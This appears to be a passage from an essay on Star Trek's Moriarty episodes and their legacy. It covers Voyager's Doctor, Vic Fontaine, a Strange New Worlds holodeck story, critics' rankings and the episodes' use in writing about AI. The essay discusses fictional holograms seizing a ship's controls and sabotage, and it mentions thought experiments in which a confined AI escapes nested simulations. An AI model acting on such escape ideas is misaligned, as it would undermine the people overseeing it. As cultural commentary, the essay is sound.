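No Star Trek episode or film has established what happened to the original Moriarty and the Countess. In the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994), the main part of the Enterprise crashes on a planet and the crew abandon it. It is unknown whether the module containing the two characters was still aboard. Near the end of the same season of *Picard*, La Forge reveals that he has spent some twenty years restoring the wreck, but nobody asks him whether he found the module. Davis joked to Kaplan that he was still "on that holodeck, somewhere", floating around with the Countess.

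In the *Voyager* episode "Alter Ego" (1997), Harry Kim has learned about Moriarty at Starfleet Academy. Chakotay, the first officer, looks Moriarty up in the ship's database to compare him with another holodeck character who seems to be self-aware but turns out to be controlled by an outside intelligence. In the animated comedy *Lower Decks*, when a superior overhears an ensign muttering threats, the ensign claims he was quoting a holodeck Moriarty. In these scenes, officers study Moriarty as a hazard or joke about him, but no one mentions Picard's unfulfilled promise to him.

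Licensed novels, comics and games give the character further adventures, but they don't bind the television writers. The fullest is the novel *The Light Fantastic*, in which he discovers the deception after the crash. By then he and the Countess have two daughters in the simulation, and the crash erases both. He kidnaps Data's daughter Lal to force Data to provide real bodies. By the end, he and the Countess have real bodies and their daughters are back. When the crew plugged in the module, they ignored the danger that more people might come into existence inside it, but the novel takes that danger seriously.

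### A hologram who can leave

The best-documented influence of the Moriarty episodes is on *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), a series about a starship stranded 70,000 light years from home. While planning it, Jeri Taylor wrote "Holo-Moriarty" in a note dated 30 July 1993. Notes from a few days later include a proposal for a holographic doctor who, like Moriarty, knows that he is a holodeck fiction. According to Memory Alpha, the writers briefly considered using Moriarty himself but couldn't think why anyone would take him along.

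The Doctor (Robert Picardo) is an emergency medical program who has to run for years because the ship's human doctor is dead. At first he can exist only where the ship has holographic projectors. In "Future's End" (1996) he gets the mobile emitter, a small device worn on his arm that runs his program and projects his body, so he can go anywhere.

The official site's *Who is Professor James Moriarty?* excuses Picard because nobody had invented the mobile emitter when Moriarty asked to leave the holodeck. The emitter's origin strengthens this excuse, since Voyager's crew get it from a man in 1996 who had looted a crashed time-travelling ship from the 29th century. If it took another five hundred years to develop, the failure of the Federation's best scientists in Picard's day is no evidence that they didn't try hard enough.

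The neglect of Moriarty is harder to excuse after Voyager reaches Earth with the emitter in 2378, nine years after he entered the module. Picard had promised to bring him back "when we know enough", and engineers now had a working example to study. Barclay was the ideal person to make the connection, but no episode shows him thinking of Moriarty again. He had plugged in the module himself, and he later worked on the project to contact Voyager and got through to the ship against orders. In "Inside Man" (2000), a hologram in Barclay's likeness borrows the emitter.

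An emitter would also have solved part of the safety problem. Because it runs the program itself, its wearer can have a body without living on the computer that steers the ship. The wearer could still use a control panel or sabotage the ship in person, though. In "Renaissance Man" (2001), kidnappers holding the Doctor's captain order him to steal part of Voyager's engine, and he impersonates several officers to do it. His shipmates forgive him. Unlike Moriarty, he was acting under duress to save someone else, and his shipmates had known him for seven years. Moriarty spent his first four years in storage, with no chance to earn that kind of trust.

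*Voyager* also reversed Moriarty's deception. In "Projections" (1995), a simulated Barclay tells the Doctor that he is really a human engineer, that the ship is a simulation, and that he must destroy it to get out. Following this advice would have destroyed the Doctor's program. A captive who suspects that his world is simulated therefore has to be careful how he tests it, especially if someone inside it is eager to suggest a test.

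### The Doctor's hearing

In "Author, Author" (2001), the Doctor writes an interactive novel, *Photons Be Free*, about a hologram whose crew mistreats him. His publisher releases a draft without his consent and argues that a hologram isn't a person and so has no rights over his work. After hearing from the Doctor's shipmates, the arbitrator declines to decide whether the Doctor is a person, but rules that he is an artist under the law and that the publisher must recall the draft.

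The arbitrator protects one specific interest of the Doctor's without first settling whether he is conscious or what he is. Picard could have sought a similar hearing for Moriarty without having to trust him with a ship. It might have given Moriarty a right to know where he was, or to have someone reconsider his confinement after a fixed time, while leaving the larger questions about his nature open.

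The ruling helps only a hologram who has written something. The episode ends with other copies of the same medical program working as labourers, and nobody has considered whether they also qualify as artists. In a *Star Trek* essay for Tor.com in 2019, Ryan Britt described such holograms as, in effect, a race of sentient slaves. He also thought the prejudice against the Doctor seemed absurd to viewers because they loved him. One reader rejected that explanation, but it fits the way the Enterprise crew treated Data and Moriarty, since a hologram's rights in these stories depend a good deal on how many friends he has.

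### A hologram who is content to stay

Vic Fontaine (James Darren), a nightclub singer in a simulated Las Vegas of 1962, appears in the last two seasons of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* (1993–1999). Like Moriarty, he knows he is a hologram, but he jokes about it and shows no wish to leave the simulation.

In "It's Only a Paper Moon" (1998), a young officer named Nog, who has lost a leg in battle, moves into Vic's hotel to avoid the real world. The program has to run around the clock for him, so Vic gets to enjoy an ordinary life, sleeping in a bed and reading a newspaper. Vic gives this up when he sees that Nog is hiding. He tells Nog to go home and switches himself off, and Nog cannot make the computer restart him. Nog returns to duty, then arranges for the program to run permanently.

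Moriarty had told Picard that he couldn't bear to live in a world he knew was an illusion. Vic shows that, at least in Star Trek, a simulated man can know the truth and still be happy. So once the ship was safe, Picard might have been able to tell Moriarty where he was without making him miserable.

Unlike Moriarty in the module, Vic has real people who visit him every night and value his advice. He can also end his own program, so he is not entirely confined. When gangsters take over his hotel in "Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang" (1999), his friends plan a robbery to save it, because resetting the program would erase his memories. If these are the reasons he is content, then Picard's decision to isolate Moriarty was a worse mistake than keeping him in a simulation.

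A less comfortable explanation is that Vic may be content because his programmer designed him to be an easy-going entertainer. The computer designed Moriarty to defeat Data, and such a character was unlikely to settle down in one street. It would be unfair to tell a restless man that he should have been born placid, and rewriting Moriarty until he liked the holodeck would have been worse than lying to him. Vic's happiness shows that a hologram can be content, but not that Moriarty was wrong to want more.

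### La Forge's mistake, a century earlier

*Star Trek: Strange New Worlds* takes place about a hundred years before Picard's time, on an earlier Enterprise. In "A Space Adventure Hour" (2025), the security chief, La'An Noonien-Singh, tests an experimental holodeck by playing the fictional detective Amelia Moon. She asks for a mystery that she herself will find challenging. DeCandido's Reactor review, *To go further and bolder than anyone ever before* (2025), identifies this as the same mistake La Forge made, because the computer designs the mystery to challenge the officer rather than the detective she is playing. StarTrek.com's *RECAP* of the episode makes the same comparison in a footnote.

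La Forge asked for an opponent who could defeat Data, while La'An asks only for a hard puzzle. The murderer is Spock, who has been helping her with the case and has been a simulation since she walked in. The holodeck had monitored her with the real Spock and predicted that she would never suspect him. As far as anyone can tell, the computer creates no new mind, and the program ends when she solves the case.

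The writers borrowed from both Moriarty episodes. The wording comes from the first, and the false colleague, whom an officer accepts because he looks and talks like a friend, comes from the second. La'An could have caught the false colleague sooner. The program was using more processing power than Scotty, the engineer, expected, partly because it was simulating one more person than La'An knew about. An engineer outside a simulation can see that kind of evidence, which is usually hidden from a captive inside.

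Scotty can't shut the program down, and it uses so much power that a burst of radiation nearly destroys the ship. La'An recommends against holodecks on active ships for the time being, and Scotty says that a holodeck needs its own computers and power supply. According to DeCandido, the captain tells Scotty to put that in a footnote in small print. The joke depends on viewers remembering what happens later, since Moriarty could not have seized control of the ship if the holodeck had had its own computer.

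### How critics rank the episodes

Critics have generally ranked the two episodes among the better ones. In 2016 The Hollywood Reporter placed "Ship in a Bottle" 21st and "Elementary, Dear Data" 26th in a list of the 100 best Star Trek episodes, out of more than 700 at the time. Time magazine named Moriarty the franchise's fifth-best villain the same year. In 2019 the entertainment site CBR ranked "Ship in a Bottle" third among holodeck stories, though the science-fiction site io9 had listed it among the worst in 2009. Such lists mostly reflect how much the people who make them like the episodes, and none is evidence that the story changed how anyone thinks about captive minds.

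### Use in writing about AI

Serious writing about AI rarely cites the episodes directly, and mostly uses them as an illustration. Fehlinger's 2001 mailing-list post recommended "Ship in a Bottle" to people already discussing simulated worlds. In 2011 Alex Knapp included Moriarty in a Forbes list of ten Star Trek stories about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might advance beyond human control. Thomas Parham's 2019 book on communication in the series uses "Ship in a Bottle" as an example of characters exploring what is real through their interactions. Parrent's thesis discusses Moriarty the most, but its subject is holographic characters and what makes someone a person. None of these works uses him to argue for a particular way of containing an AI.

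Philosophers who want an artificial mind from Star Trek usually choose Data. Ned Block used him to discuss the harder problem of consciousness, and Hanley defended Data's claim to be a person. Data suits them better than Moriarty because he has his own brain and a long record of behaviour. Anyone who uses Moriarty must first explain whether the mind belongs to him or to the ship's computer.

The episodes also resemble several later arguments about confinement. Bradley and Saad's Emma believes that she has escaped when she hasn't, and Soares imagines a captive escaping from one simulation after another. The resemblance alone doesn't show that these ideas descend from Moriarty. Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3* already had worlds inside worlds, with simulated people who learn what they are and try to get out, and Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed it for German television in 1973. Anyone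 thinking about how to confine an intelligent machine could also reach the idea independently.

AI-generated writing has given one scene in the first episode a meaning its writers can't have planned. Before La Forge misspeaks, the computer makes a "new" Holmes mystery by combining two old ones, and Pulaski objects that it isn't original. In the comments on DeCandido's review of "A Space Adventure Hour", the novelist Christopher L. Bennett wrote that such scenes had seemed harmless in the 1980s and 1990s. Now that companies train AI on writers' books, he found it hard not to see it as dystopian when a character asks a computer for a story in somebody else's style. Another novelist, C.T. Phipps, replied that ChatGPT had given him a story about a supervillain kidnapping demonic kittens when he asked for one in his own style.
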